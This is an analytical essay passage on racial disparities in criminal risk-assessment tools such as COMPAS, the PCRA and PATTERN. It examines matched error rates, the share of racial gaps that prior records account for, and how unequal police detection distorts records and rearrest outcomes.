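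The matched comparison supports the conclusion that the court would have labeled the 90 people left out the same way if they had been in group A with the same record. They have the same records as the 200 people who stayed in, and the auditor chose at random which ones to leave out. All 200 members of group A with three or more priors also got the label.

An auditor can also close the gap without leaving anyone out of group B. Matching by addition counts members of group A with long records more than once, and reweighting can give either group the other's mix of records. The results are equal between the groups each time, but the rates vary widely:

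| Records in both groups (none / one or two / three or more) | False-positive rate in both | False-negative rate in both |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number in each band (200 / 300 / 200) | 15% | 53.3% |
| Group A's records (500 / 300 / 200) | 9.4% | 61.1% |
| Group B's records (200 / 300 / 500) | 30.6% | 31.4% |
| Larger number in each band (500 / 300 / 500) | 20.5% | 38.6% |

The 15% describes a population that the auditor assembled, so it is not a corrected estimate of either group's false-positive rate, and only the absence of a gap is informative. If the comparison uses group B's own records, all 150 false positives remain and the gap still disappears, because the auditor has given group A as many people with long records as group B has.

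Matching can greatly change the population being studied, so a matched error rate depends partly on the matching procedure. Honenberger and colleagues started with 8,732 Black and white defendants from Broward County, 51% of whom had more than one prior. They drew 1,000 pairs with the same sex, age, charge and number of prior convictions, reusing some people up to seven times. Only 20% of the people in this sample had more than one prior, probably because exact matches are harder to find for long records. When they matched on broad bands of age and priors instead, the share rose to 75%. They warn that matching can introduce biases of its own.

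Even in the idealized example, two questions about the 90 remain open. One is whether a 70% risk justifies the penalty. If a court should punish only people whose risk is above 75%, then all the high-risk labels are mistaken. The score still passes the matched test, because the court makes the same mistake about everyone with that record, but the mistake affects 500 people in group B and 200 in group A. Beigang separates predictive fairness from allocative fairness and treats equalized odds and predictive parity as predictive criteria, so a matched comparison could show that the score is fair without showing that the penalty is.

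Comparing people with the same record also leaves open why so many people in group B have three or more priors. Someone who will never reoffend, but does not yet know their record, would still have reason to prefer being in group A. Matching takes the records as given, and whether a fair comparison may do so is a separate moral question.

### What overall balance does to people with the same record

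If a court instead balances the error rates of the whole groups, it loses balance among people with the same record. Under the earlier lottery, which gives both groups a false-positive rate of 9.4%, a non-reoffender with three priors is certain to be labeled in group A but has a 30.6% chance in group B. Such a person in group A would rather be in group B and, unlike Long's Filbert, has a reason to complain. In the matched groups, the lottery's false-positive rates are 15% for A and 4.6% for B. Chouldechova warns that equal overall rates do not guarantee equal rates within categories of prior record.

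Equal overall rates can also hide discrimination. Di Bello and colleagues imagine a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones, and prosecutors who bring weak cases against Black people but only strong ones against white people. The weak cases add many clearly innocent Black defendants, whom even this jury acquits. The rate of false convictions can then be the same for both races, even though a Black defendant would have been more likely to be acquitted on the same evidence if he were white.

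This can also happen with the discriminating court described earlier, where the groups have the same records but the cutoff is one prior in group B and three in group A. Suppose police bring in 2,400 more members of group B with no priors, 1,920 of whom will not reoffend. Group B's false-positive rate falls from 37.5% to 9.4%, the same as group A's, even though the court still uses the same cutoffs. Matching on priors would expose the discrimination, since people with one or two priors are all labeled high-risk in group B and never in group A.

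For the original two groups, no useful rule both treats equal records equally and equalizes the group-wide error rates. A court that treats equal records equally can choose only what share of people to label in each of the three bands, and those shares must be the same for both groups. The groups will have equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates only if the court labels the same share of people in every band, which means labeling people at random, regardless of record. The court could equalize the false-positive rates alone, but if it labeled everyone with three or more priors, it would also have to label at least 71% of the people with none.

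## How much of the gap in real data do prior records account for?

In the two-group example, prior records account for the whole 21-point gap in false-positive rates. The gap in Broward County was about as large, but COMPAS has other inputs, and people with the same number of priors can differ in many ways that affect their scores.

The share of the gap that prior records account for depends on how one defines the record and which gap one measures. For the two tools with usable figures, COMPAS and a federal tool called the PCRA, the number of priors alone accounts for about 30% of the difference between average Black and white scores. In Broward County, comparing people of similar age, sex, charge and number of priors removes roughly 30% to 60% of the difference in false-positive rates, depending on the method.

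### The gap in average scores

Federal probation officers fill in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) when someone begins a term of supervision after prison. They use it to decide how closely to supervise the person and which services to offer. Federal courts do not use it for sentencing. Its 15 items are worth up to 18 points, 9 of them for criminal history. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, measured how much each part contributes to the racial difference in scores. Lowenkamp worked for the office that developed the tool and was one of the three criminologists who defended COMPAS against ProPublica.

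They started with 48,475 Black and white people whom officers had assessed between 2010 and 2013, and followed each for at least a year. They then randomly paired Black people with white people of the same age, sex and type of offense, which left 16,537 of each race. (The abstracts of both the manuscript and the published article give the sample as 34,794, but the manuscript's analyses use these 33,074 people.) They did not match on prior record, because they wanted to measure its contribution.

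Black people in the matched sample averaged 7.37 points and white people 6.23. The table shows how much each part of the tool contributes to the 1.14-point difference.

| Part of the PCRA | Black-white difference in points | Share of the total difference |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history, all items | 0.75 | 66% |
| – Number of prior arrests | 0.32 | 28% |
| – Past violent offenses | 0.15 | 13% |
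| – Varied offending | 0.10 | 9% |
| – Violations of supervision | 0.09 | 8% |
| – Misconduct in custody | 0.08 | 7% |
| Employment and education | 0.32 | 28% |
| Social networks | 0.07 | 6% |
| Attitudes | 0.04 | 3% |
| Substance abuse | −0.03 | −3% |

The study's best-known figure, 66% of the gap, is for the whole criminal-history section. The number of prior arrests contributes less than half of that, and no more than employment and education do. The manuscript's text also overstates the difference between the groups in prior arrests, giving it as 0.41 standard deviations. Its own table reports 0.30, which matches the means and spreads listed there.

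Without matching, the score difference grows to 1.9 points and the share from criminal history rises to 73%. Some of that increase is probably due to age. The PCRA's criminal history score includes two points for anyone under 26, and the Black people in the unmatched sample were younger on average. Matching people by age removes that contribution.

The size of the difference also depends on how a jurisdiction counts a record. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite data from four sets of sentencing guidelines in which Black defendants' criminal-history scores were 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations higher. Skeem also co-wrote an earlier review of 21 studies, which found a difference of only 0.06 on another criminal-history scale that also predicts recidivism well. A tool's designers can therefore affect the gap by choosing what counts as a prior and how many points it adds.

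Northpointe does not publish its formula, so researchers have to infer what COMPAS does from its scores. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, did this for 4,775 Black, white and Hispanic men in Broward County. The Black men had 4.36 priors on average and the white men 2.22. With age, charge, juvenile record and neighborhood characteristics held constant, each additional prior was associated with a score about 0.09 standard deviations higher. The difference of 2.14 priors therefore accounts for about 0.20 of the 0.69 standard deviation gap between the average Black and white scores, or 29%.

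This is very close to the PCRA's 28%, but the agreement may be partly luck. The PCRA gives no extra points beyond the seventh arrest, whereas in Jabri's model every prior adds the same amount. The samples also differ, since Jabri did not match the men by age. The Black men were five years younger on average, and age explained more of the variation in COMPAS scores than priors did.

### The link between race and rearrest

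A longer record could raise a group's scores without a matching difference in reoffending. Skeem and Lowenkamp checked for this in two ways. They first compared rearrest rates for Black and white people in the same PCRA category. In the lowest category, 12% of Black and 10% of white people were rearrested. The rates were 30% and 27% in the next category, 49% and 48% in the third, and 62% and 66% in the highest. The PCRA is thus nearly as well calibrated by race as the score in the two-group example, and the groups' average scores still differ.

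They then tested whether criminal history is a mediator between race and violent rearrest, meaning a variable through which one affects the other. Police arrested 9% of the Black people and 6% of the white people for a violent offense during the follow-up. One statistical model estimated how strongly race is associated with criminal history, and another estimated how strongly race and criminal history each predict violent rearrest when both are included. The indirect effect, which is the association between race and criminal history multiplied by the effect of criminal history on rearrest, was 0.29. The direct effect of race, with criminal history held constant, was 0.09. Criminal history therefore accounted for 0.29 out of 0.38, or 76%, of the association between race and violent rearrest.

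The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that criminal history has become a proxy for race. Skeem and Lowenkamp reply that a proxy predicts an outcome only because it is correlated with a better predictor. Race would then have to predict violent rearrest better than criminal history does, but its correlation with violent rearrest was 0.05, compared with 0.21 for criminal history. This is a good answer to the claim that criminal history merely stands in for race. It does not address the complaint that relying on criminal history increases racial disparities, and Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that it does.

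The 76% does not show that a long record causes rearrest. If police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, residents there may have both longer records and more rearrests, and the model would attribute the effect of policing to the record. Skeem and Lowenkamp say that associations cannot establish the cause. The figure also covers the whole criminal-history section, so the share for prior arrests alone is probably smaller.

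The remaining 24% matters for the matching argument because Beigang's reconciliation requires that people with the same record have the same chance of reoffending in both groups. This was nearly true in the federal data, but Black and white people with the same criminal-history score still differed slightly in violent rearrest.

### The gap in false-positive rates

The PCRA study compares scores, not errors, so the evidence on false positives comes from Broward County. Chouldechova sorted defendants there into bands by number of priors and compared non-reoffenders within each band. In both races, those with more priors were more often falsely labeled high risk. But a considerable gap between Black and white defendants remained even in the bands with few priors, and also among people charged with misdemeanors. If most of the gap came from defendants with serious charges and many priors, it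 should have shrunk sharply among those with short records.

Chouldechova then modeled which of the defendants who were not rearrested had COMPAS scores above 4. The odds of such a score were 0.81 for Black defendants in this group and 0.31 for white ones, a ratio of about 2.6. Adjusting for age, sex, number of priors and the seriousness of the charge together reduced the ratio to 1.72.

White non-reoffenders had a 23% chance of a false label. For a white defendant with that chance, an odds ratio of 1.72 implies a chance of about 35% for a Black defendant with the same four features. The actual rate for Black non-reoffenders was 45%, so by this rough estimate the four features account for about half of the gap. They may account for somewhat more, because adding strong predictors to this type of model tends to raise the odds ratio for race even when the predictors are unrelated to race.

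In the same model, each prior raised the odds of a false label by about 33%, and ten extra years of age more than halved them. Men had 25% lower odds than women with the same other features, which fits the finding that women reoffend less often than men with the same COMPAS score. The seriousness of the charge made no clear difference.

Honenberger and colleagues used matching instead of a regression model, and measured the gaps in the Broward data before and after matching. Before matching, the gap in false-positive rates was 22.4 points, close to ProPublica's, although they used a different extract of the data.

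| Records compared | False-positive gap, before and after matching | Predictive-value gap, before and after matching | People with more than one prior, before and after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charges, same age and number of priors | 22.4 → 8.4 points | 5.1 → 2.6 points | 51% → 20% |
| All charges, same band of age and priors | 22.4 → 12.5 points | 5.1 → 7.2 points | 51% → 75% |
| Battery charges, matched by adding records | 16.1 → 11.1 points | 8.2 → 8.0 points | 33% → 33% |
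| Battery charges, matched by deleting records | 16.1 → 11.1 points | 8.2 → 4.5 points | 33% → 32% |
| Theft charges, matched by adding records | 16.4 → 9.3 points | 3.5 → 4.0 points | 47% → 47% |

Matching removes 62% of the gap in the first row, but this may overstate how much records and age explain. Matching changed the length of the records so much in the first two sets that Honenberger and colleagues recommend against using either. In the first set, the Black false-positive rate fell from 49% to 35%, and part of the smaller gap may reflect a population in which COMPAS gives fewer people high scores.

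The battery and theft sets are more trustworthy because matching left the length of records almost unchanged. In these sets, matching removed 31% of the false-positive gap for battery and 43% for theft. But they group people into only three categories of priors (none, one, and more than one), so someone with two priors can match someone with 20. If Black defendants in the top category tend to have more priors than white defendants in it, as the averages in Jabri's data suggest, the number of priors still accounts for some of the remaining gap.

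Matching did less to close the gap in predictive values, which shrank in two of the data sets, barely changed in one, and grew in the other two. Perfect matching in Beigang's model brings both gaps to zero, but here the two criteria moved closer together mainly because the false-positive gap shrank. Black non-reoffenders were still more likely than white ones to be labeled high risk in every set, and Honenberger and colleagues conclude that this strengthens the charge that the scores are unfair by error rates. They give no margins of error, which matters most for the small changes in predictive values.

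The last chapter of Beigang's thesis is a case study that applies the predictive fairness criteria from earlier chapters to a popular recidivism tool. These criteria go beyond matched error rates. One of them, causal relevance fairness, relaxes the better-known requirement that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group.

### Why a gap remains

Part of the remaining gap may come from imperfect adjustment. A count gives a ten-year-old shoplifting conviction the same weight as a recent robbery, and in Chouldechova's model, going from no priors to one raises the odds by the same proportion as going from 14 to 15. Neither Chouldechova nor Honenberger and colleagues adjusted for juvenile records. The Black men in Jabri's sample averaged 0.105 juvenile felonies, compared with 0.041 for the white men, and Northpointe has listed juvenile delinquency as an input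 to the recidivism scale.

The rest comes from other inputs. In Jabri's data, age, charge, priors and juvenile record together explain only 52% of the variation in COMPAS scores. Northpointe's list also includes drug involvement and criminal associates, and the questionnaire asks about crime in the defendant's neighborhood.

A gap that comes from these inputs does not prove that they are biased, since adding age to the accurate score in the two-group example also produced a gap. The important question is how much the inputs help predict rearrest.

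Jabri investigated how much of the gap neighborhoods account for. Using half of the data, Jabri estimated how COMPAS scores varied with five characteristics of a defendant's census tract: the shares of residents who were Black, Hispanic, poor, college-educated and in the labor force. For the other half, Jabri subtracted the estimated contribution of these characteristics from each person's score and labeled the same number of people high risk as before.

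Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.8% for COMPAS to 62.5% for the score without the neighborhood part. But the false-positive rate for Black men fell from 50.7% to 47.5%, and the rate for white men rose from 21.9% to 27.1%. The gap shrank from 28.8 points to 20.4, so neighborhood characteristics accounted for about 29% of it. More than half of that reduction came from more false positives among white men, which a court might not regard as an improvement.

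Jabri's estimates allow a direct comparison between neighborhoods and priors. Predictive fit here measures how well a model predicts rearrest for people outside the data used to fit it. A model that used only the base rate would have a fit of zero.

| | Number of priors | Neighborhood characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the explained variation in COMPAS scores | 29% | 4% |
| Share of the Black-white difference in average scores | 29% | 21% |
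| Predictive fit with the input, and without it | 0.097 → 0.054 | 0.097 → 0.094 |

Priors and neighborhood characteristics each account for a large part of the racial gap in scores. Removing priors from the model eliminates almost half of its predictive fit, while removing neighborhood characteristics barely reduces it. Priors account for about the same share of the racial gap as of scores in general, but the share for neighborhood characteristics is five times as large in the gap as in scores in general. Living in a tract with a poverty rate 14 percentage points higher adds about as much to a man's COMPAS score as one more prior.

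These results are a strong reason not to use neighborhood data, but Jabri could not see whether COMPAS uses addresses. The tract characteristics may partly stand in for a defendant's answers about friends, drugs or work, so removing addresses from a tool might change less than the estimates suggest. The comparison is more reliable for a designer deciding whether to add neighborhood data to a tool that already uses age and priors, because the neighborhood data would add little accuracy.

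Dropping prior records from a score would remove one of the largest sources of the racial gap, but also one of the two best predictors in the data, the other being age.

### The federal prison tool now in use

These studies use data from 2010 to 2016. More recent evidence concerns PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the Federal Bureau of Prisons applies to people in its custody. PATTERN combines the prior record, including criminal history points and past violence, with age, misconduct in prison and completed programs. Separate versions for men and women predict any recidivism and violent recidivism. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to check the tool every year.

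The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examines the version the Bureau adopted in April 2022. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year, 45% of whom were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years. The tool's AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, slightly higher than the 0.73 for the score in the two-group example.

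The review also found that PATTERN overpredicts general recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. In the reviews of earlier release groups, people of these three backgrounds were less likely to reoffend than white people with the same score. The original version of the tool had the same problem, and the 2022 revision neither solved nor worsened it.

This miscalibration runs opposite to the small differences in the COMPAS data, where Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants in the same risk band. It also differs from the error in the PCRA, which slightly overestimated violent rearrest for white people. Finding that one tool's scores mean the same thing for each race therefore does not show that another tool's scores do, even when both rely heavily on criminal history.

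Longer records, even accurately counted, cannot fully explain the racial gap in PATTERN scores. If Black people reoffend less often than white people with the same score, part of their higher average score does not reflect a difference in measured reoffending. If this mismatch also appears among people with the same value on every item, not just the same total score, matching will not reconcile balance with predictive parity.

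The overprediction can lengthen a person's time in prison. People with eligible offenses earn ten days of credit toward early release or a transfer for every 30 days they spend in approved programs. Those in the minimum-risk and low-risk categories can earn five more. A Black man whom PATTERN wrongly places just above the low-risk cutoff cannot earn those extra five days.

The attorney general moved the cutoffs for general recidivism in 2022, which reduced the racial effect of the categories but did not change the scores. In September 2023 the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to measure reconviction instead of rearrest. The National Institute of Justice says a tool built on reconvictions might reduce some of the overprediction, but in August 2024 it could not say when the data would be ready.

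## Does a prior record measure the same thing in both groups?

Moving PATTERN from rearrest to reconviction would change what its designers count as reoffending. Designers face the same choice with the prior record, because they pick the rules for counting priors. The count measures how often police, prosecutors or courts recorded an offense, not how often the person committed one. The two-group example assumes that three priors mean the same thing in group A and group B, which may not be true of real records.

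### How a tool counts a record

The PCRA counts arrests, so an arrest that led to no conviction adds as much as one that led to prison. The research tool that Picard and colleagues built for New York counts convictions instead. This leaves out many weak or mistaken arrests, but convictions also depend on what prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges do, so counting them can shrink or widen a racial gap. Suppose police make an arrest for 50% of group A's offenses and 75% of group B's. If courts throw out the weakest cases, so that 60% of A's arrests and 40% of B's end in conviction, then 30% of each group's offenses lead to a conviction and the gap disappears. If the conviction rates are instead 50% for A and 60% for B, then 25% of A's offenses and 45% of B's lead to a conviction, a wider gap than in arrests.

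A single event can also add several priors to a record. If officers stop a car and charge the driver with possessing drugs, resisting arrest and driving without a license, a tool that counts arrests adds one prior, while a tool that counts charges adds three. Black and Latino drivers are more exposed to such encounters. *Re-Punished for the Past* (Ghandnoosh, Boxerman and Barry, 2026), a report for the advocacy group The Sentencing Project, reports that police search 6.2% of the Black drivers they pull over, 9.2% of Latino drivers and 3.6% of white drivers. A record can also grow faster once it exists, because police are more likely to book an arrested person who already has a record than someone without one who was arrested for the same offense, according to research cited in the report.

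Another choice is whether to count juvenile offenses. Amelkin and Pugliese (2024) find that offenses committed before age 18 lengthen federal sentences for thousands of people each year. Ghandnoosh and colleagues cite research in Pennsylvania and Arizona showing that arrest records overstate the offending of Black and Latino youth compared with white youth, partly because of differences in enforcement. Pennsylvania now ignores juvenile adjudications for the least serious group of offenses. According to For The Defense, a lawyers' magazine, it drops the next group once a person is 25, and the most serious ones only after 10 or 15 years without a crime. Washington's legislature excluded most juvenile adjudications from adult sentencing scores in 2023, and Minnesota's sentencing commission agreed to do so in 2025.

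Racial gaps in record scores vary between states that use different rules. Among people sentenced to ten years or more, Black people's average record score was 46% higher than white people's in Pennsylvania, 30% higher in Maryland, 28% higher in Minnesota and 2% lower in Washington. The states also differ in policing and in who receives such long sentences, so the counting rules may explain only some of this variation.

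### Convictions that never expire

Old convictions also predict reoffending less well than recent ones. Ghandnoosh and colleagues recommend counting only convictions from the past seven years. According to research they cite, people with a record who go about seven years without an arrest are almost no more likely to be arrested than people with no record. Reitz and Uggen (2025), writing to Minnesota's commission on behalf of a sentencing research institute, agree that prior convictions help predict reoffending but think their weight in sentencing should shrink with time.

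Most jurisdictions with sentencing guidelines already discount old convictions in one of two ways, both described in the Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission's discussion paper *Criminal History Score Wash-Out Periods* (2022). Under a decay policy, a conviction drops out of the count after a fixed period. Under a gap policy, it drops out only if the person has stayed crime-free for a set period, most commonly ten years.

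A gap policy seems better at identifying people who have changed, but it treats anyone with no recorded crime as crime-free. Suppose two people each commit two minor offenses in the ten years after an old conviction. If police detect half of such offenses where the first person lives, that person has a 25% chance of a clean record for the decade. If police detect three quarters where the second person lives, the chance is about 6%. Under a gap policy, the old conviction would therefore still count far more often for the second person, although their conduct was the same, whereas a decay policy would discount it equally for both.

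When a score counts convictions no matter how old they are, past enforcement also affects present scores. The law professor Sandra Mayson notes in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the Black arrest rate for violent crimes was more than six times the white rate in every year of the 1980s, and at least three times as high in every year up to 2012. A Black man in his late fifties can still have a record from the 1980s. If the higher ratio in that decade reflected harsher policing as well as more crime, a lifetime count would include some of the effect of that policing in his 2026 score.

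### When police detect one group's offenses more often

One group may have longer records because its members committed more offenses, or because police and prosecutors recorded more of the offenses they committed. Rearrest data mix these two causes in the same way, which complicates an audit.

Suppose that 60% of people in each group reoffend, but police catch 50% of group A's reoffenders and 75% of group B's. The measured rearrest rates are then 30% for group A and 45% for group B. A score calibrated to rearrest assigns group B an average risk one and a half times that of group A, even though the two groups are equally likely to reoffend.

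An auditor with only the arrest data cannot detect this. The score passes a calibration check because its predictions, 30% and 45%, match the shares of groups A and B that police rearrest. The data would look the same if 40% of group A and 60% of group B reoffended and police caught 75% of reoffenders in both. In that case group B really would be one and a half times as risky.

The audit also counts people who reoffended without being caught as non-reoffenders. They make up 300 of the 700 people with no new arrest in group A and 150 of the 550 in group B. The audit's false-positive rate is therefore wrong in both groups, by different amounts.

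Lum and Shah (2019), in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, give a more extreme hypothetical case. Half of Black defendants and half of white defendants commit a serious crime before trial, but police rearrest all of the Black reoffenders and only half of the white ones. A model predicts rearrest with perfect accuracy, so it flags half of the Black defendants and a quarter of the white ones. The impossibility theorem does not apply to perfect predictions, and the model satisfies both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria. Yet it flags every Black defendant who commits a serious crime and only half of the white defendants who do.

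Unequal detection can also make an accurate score look biased. If a score correctly gave all 2,000 people in the first example a 60% risk, an auditor would find that police rearrested 30% of group A and 45% of group B, and would conclude that the score understates group B's risk. Lum and Shah found this pattern in the New York tool. In every risk category but the lowest, police rearrested white defendants for felonies less often than Black and Hispanic defendants. The tool may underrate the risk of Black and Hispanic defendants, or police may have caught a larger share of those who reoffended.

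### The same gap in the priors

If police detected past offenses at the same unequal rates, the prior-offense count is distorted too. Under the simplifying assumption that a record contains a fixed proportion of a person's offenses, two priors represent four offenses in group A (2 ÷ 0.50) and about 2.7 in group B (2 ÷ 0.75). Someone with four past offenses would have two priors in group A and three in group B, so a cutoff of three priors would label only the person in group B high-risk. These proportions are averages, so a person with two priors may have offended only twice and been caught both times.

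Unequal recording of offenses undermines the matched comparison, and the matched figures cannot reveal the problem. Suppose two people, one from each group, have two priors each and keep offending at their old pace over a second period of the same length. The member of group A commits four more offenses, and police record two. The member of group B commits 2.7, and police also record two. People with equal records are then equally likely to be rearrested, which is the condition that Beigang's reconciliation needs. It holds because the record and the outcome are distorted by the same proportion. The matched groups would have equal error rates and equal predictive values, although the members of group A had committed about 50% more offenses than the members of group B with the same record.

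Sorting prior arrests into bands hides some of the distortion and concentrates the rest at the cutoffs between bands. The PCRA gives one point for one or two prior arrests, two points for three to six, and three points for seven or more. At the detection rates above, eight offenses lead to four arrests in group A and six in group B, and both earn two points. Four offenses lead to two arrests in A and three in B, which earn one point and two points respectively.

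Such a gap can arise even if no officer treats the two groups differently. Suppose police detect 75% of offenses in one city and 50% in another, regardless of race, and that 80% of group B but only 20% of group A live in the first city. Police would then detect 70% of group B's offenses and 55% of group A's.

### More offending, or more arrests per offense?

Raw arrest rates cannot separate differences in offending from differences in detection. According to Mayson, the Black arrest rate in the United States in 2017 was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness, and about seven times the white rate for murder and robbery. To learn how much of this gap comes from detection, researchers need a measure of offending that does not depend on the police. The quality of that measure varies greatly by offense.

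The clearest evidence of unequal detection concerns drugs. Ghandnoosh and colleagues cite the American Civil Liberties Union's finding that in 2018 Black people were 3.6 times as likely as white people to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although they used it at 1.2 times the white rate. That is three times as many arrests per user. The ratio per offense may be slightly lower, since people who smoke in the street are more likely to be arrested than people who smoke at home, but differences in use cannot account for most of the gap.

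Such arrests can be a large part of a tool's data. The New York tool that Lum and Shah examined was trained on data about people arrested in the first half of 2009, when the police stop-and-frisk program was near its peak. A federal court later ruled that police had carried out the program in a racially discriminatory way. Drug charges made up 30% of the felony arrests in the data and weapon possession another 9%. Stops commonly led to both, though the data did not record which arrests came from a stop. In Manhattan, police made 4.5 felony drug arrests per thousand Black residents and 0.3 per thousand white residents, a ratio of about 16 to 1. In Queens and the Bronx, the ratio was about 3 to 1. Lum and Shah caution that real differences in drug dealing could explain part of this, and they had to assume that people were arrested near home, which is doubtful in Manhattan.

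*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a brief from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, compares the race of people arrested for violent crimes with the race of offenders as victims described them in a national survey. Interviewers reached 151,055 households, and victims gave the offender's race or ethnicity in 86% of violent incidents.

| Black share / white share of | Offenders in the survey | Offenders in incidents reported to police | People arrested |
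|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfatal violent crime | 29% / 52% | 35% / 48% | 33% / 46% |
| Rape, robbery and aggravated assault | 36% / 44% | 43% / 41% | 36% / 39% |

For the three serious crimes, Beck found that neither the Black nor the white share of arrests differed significantly from that group's share of offenders. For all nonfatal violent crime, which includes simple assault, white people made up a significantly smaller share of arrests than of offenders. The ratio of the Black share to the white share was 0.55 among offenders in the survey and 0.72 among people arrested, so police arrested about 1.3 times as many Black as white people per offender. The ratio was already 0.72 among offenders in reported incidents, so nearly all of that difference had arisen by the time the police knew of the crime. Victims and witnesses, as well as officers, therefore help to decide whose offenses enter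 the record. For the serious crimes, the same calculation gives about 1.1, and the difference from 1 is well within sampling error.

This question is hardest to answer for property crime. Mayson cites FBI data showing that police cleared 45.6% of violent offenses but only 17.6% of property offenses by making an arrest in 2017. Burglary victims rarely see the burglar, so victim surveys can't describe the people who committed the other 82% of property offenses.

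These figures give a rough idea of how much detection could explain in Broward County. In Jabri's sample, Black men had nearly twice as many priors as white men. If both had offended equally often, police would have had to record Black men's offenses at nearly twice the rate. The ratio is well below two for violent crime and above two for marijuana, so the answer depends on which offenses make up the records, which a total count doesn't show.

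### The defense of violent arrest

Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that arrests for drug and public-order offenses depend heavily on police discretion. They therefore rely mainly on arrests for violent offenses, which they call the most unbiased outcome available, and give three reasons to trust them. About 60% of robbery victims describe their assailants as Black, which is close to the share among people arrested. Surveys that ask people about their own offending show similar racial differences, particularly for serious and violent crimes. When a person's changeable risk factors on the PCRA improve or worsen, the chance of rearrest also changes, so arrests seem to track behavior.

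The first reason has held up reasonably well. Black people made up 51% of robbery offenders in the 2018 survey, and Beck's national comparison for serious violent crime supports the claim for Black and white people. The support is weaker for Hispanic people, who made up 12% of the offenders in serious incidents reported to police but 21% of those arrested, though victims often cannot tell whether an assailant is Hispanic. The survey also leaves out murder.

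*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) tests the same claim on police reports of violent offenses from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. The gap between Black and white offenders' chances of arrest varied in size and direction with the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates differed widely between places and types of offense. Although violent arrests are a roughly even-handed measure nationally, a court therefore cannot assume that they are in its own county.

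The evidence from self-reports is more mixed. Mayson cites a study of young people in three cities that found substantial racial differences in police contact even after adjusting for the offenses they admitted. Another study she cites found that neighborhood racial makeup explained differences in arrest that individual delinquency did not. These studies cover young people and all kinds of offending, so they do not directly contradict Skeem and Lowenkamp's claim about serious violence. The third reason is weak because, in the detection example, group B's arrests are inflated by half even though people who offend more are arrested more in both groups.

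Skeem and Lowenkamp's data give some further support to their view. In their matched sample, police rearrested 31% of Black people and 24% of white people for any offense, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio for violent offenses was 1.5. If police discretion were the main cause of the racial difference in rearrests, we would expect a larger ratio for offenses that leave officers more discretion.

An outcome measured equally well in both groups can also reveal a distorted record. Suppose violent crimes were equally likely to lead to arrest in both groups, but group B's priors were inflated. Members of group B would have offended less than members of group A with the same record, and would be rearrested for violence less often. This did not happen in the federal data. Criminal history was the only one of the PCRA's five parts on which Black and white people with the same score had similar rearrest rates,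 and for violence the Black rate was slightly higher. This is hard to reconcile with a record that greatly exaggerates Black people's offending, unless violent arrests exaggerate it as well.

PATTERN gives the opposite result, overpredicting reoffending by Black people. This may be because enforcement was more unequal when people acquired their priors than when researchers followed them after release, which would distort the prior-offense counts more than the reoffending data. PATTERN has many other inputs, so this is only a guess.

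Even a perfect defense of violent arrest as an outcome measure applies only to tools that predict violent arrest. COMPAS's general recidivism scale and the New York tool predict broader outcomes. In the federal sample, 27% of people had some new arrest and 7% had a violent one, so a tool limited to violence would leave out about three quarters of the people who were rearrested. The defense also does not apply to the priors, which include arrests of every kind. The typical person in the federal sample was serving a term for a drug offense.

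### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson argues more generally that predictions reflect past data because they assume that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate predictor of arrest will rate Black people as riskier, whatever its formula. She therefore considers the choice of event to predict more important than the choice of inputs. Leaving out the prior-offense count, or adjusting the scores until the groups match, distorts the prediction without changing the difference in past arrests.

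Mayson argues that replacing the score with a judge's intuition does not help, because judges also reason from past arrests and convictions, but less precisely and less visibly.

The right response depends on the source of the disparity. If arrest rates are skewed relative to offending, designers should predict something else, and if no available data fairly represent serious crime, Mayson thinks nobody has a basis for predicting it. Designers should not predict "any arrest" instead just because the data are easy to get. If offending rates differ between the groups, because of poverty and segregation for example, equalizing the scores makes the tool miss more crimes. Many of the victims will be Black, since most violent crime occurs within racial groups. When the statistician Richard Berk adjusted juvenile data so that equal shares of Black and white youth were predicted to be rearrested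 for violence, the forecasts missed 98% of the violent rearrests of Black youth and 92% of those of white youth.

Correcting for detection has the same problem when nobody knows the detection rates. In the earlier example, a court that knew police caught 50% of reoffenders in group A and 75% in the other group could divide the rearrest rates by those figures and recover the true reoffending rate of 60% for both. But if police caught 75% in both groups, the true rates would be 40% and 60%, and the same correction would overstate group A's risk by 20 points. Mayson takes no position on whether the racial difference in violent arrests reflects a difference in offending.

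Her rule would therefore be hard to apply to most current tools. Researchers can check arrests for violence against victim surveys, but they have no comparable check for burglary, and for drugs the available check suggests that arrests are a poor guide to offending. Applied strictly, the rule would leave courts with little more than scores for violence, and judges would still use the same records to form their own views of the other risks.

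Mayson also proposes that courts respond to high scores with support instead of restraint where they can. An inflated score would then bring someone help they may not need, which is a much smaller wrong than needless detention. Support and restraint can overlap, however. Under the PCRA, a high score brings closer supervision along with services, and a person who refuses the services violates the terms of release. Skeem and Lowenkamp note that officers who know the scores have discretion over reporting such violations, and past violations of supervision add a point to the score.

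## Should a fair comparison hold fixed a record that racial inequality helped shape?

Matching takes the records of groups A and B as given. It left out 300 of the 500 members of group B with three or more priors because group A had only 200 such people to compare them with. Suppose that three priors mean three offenses in either group, so group B's longer records reflect more offending and not unequal policing. Suppose also that racial inequality caused part of that offending, through segregated housing, underfunded schools and a shortage of jobs. An auditor who compares only people with equal records leaves that history out.

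### What makes an input legitimate

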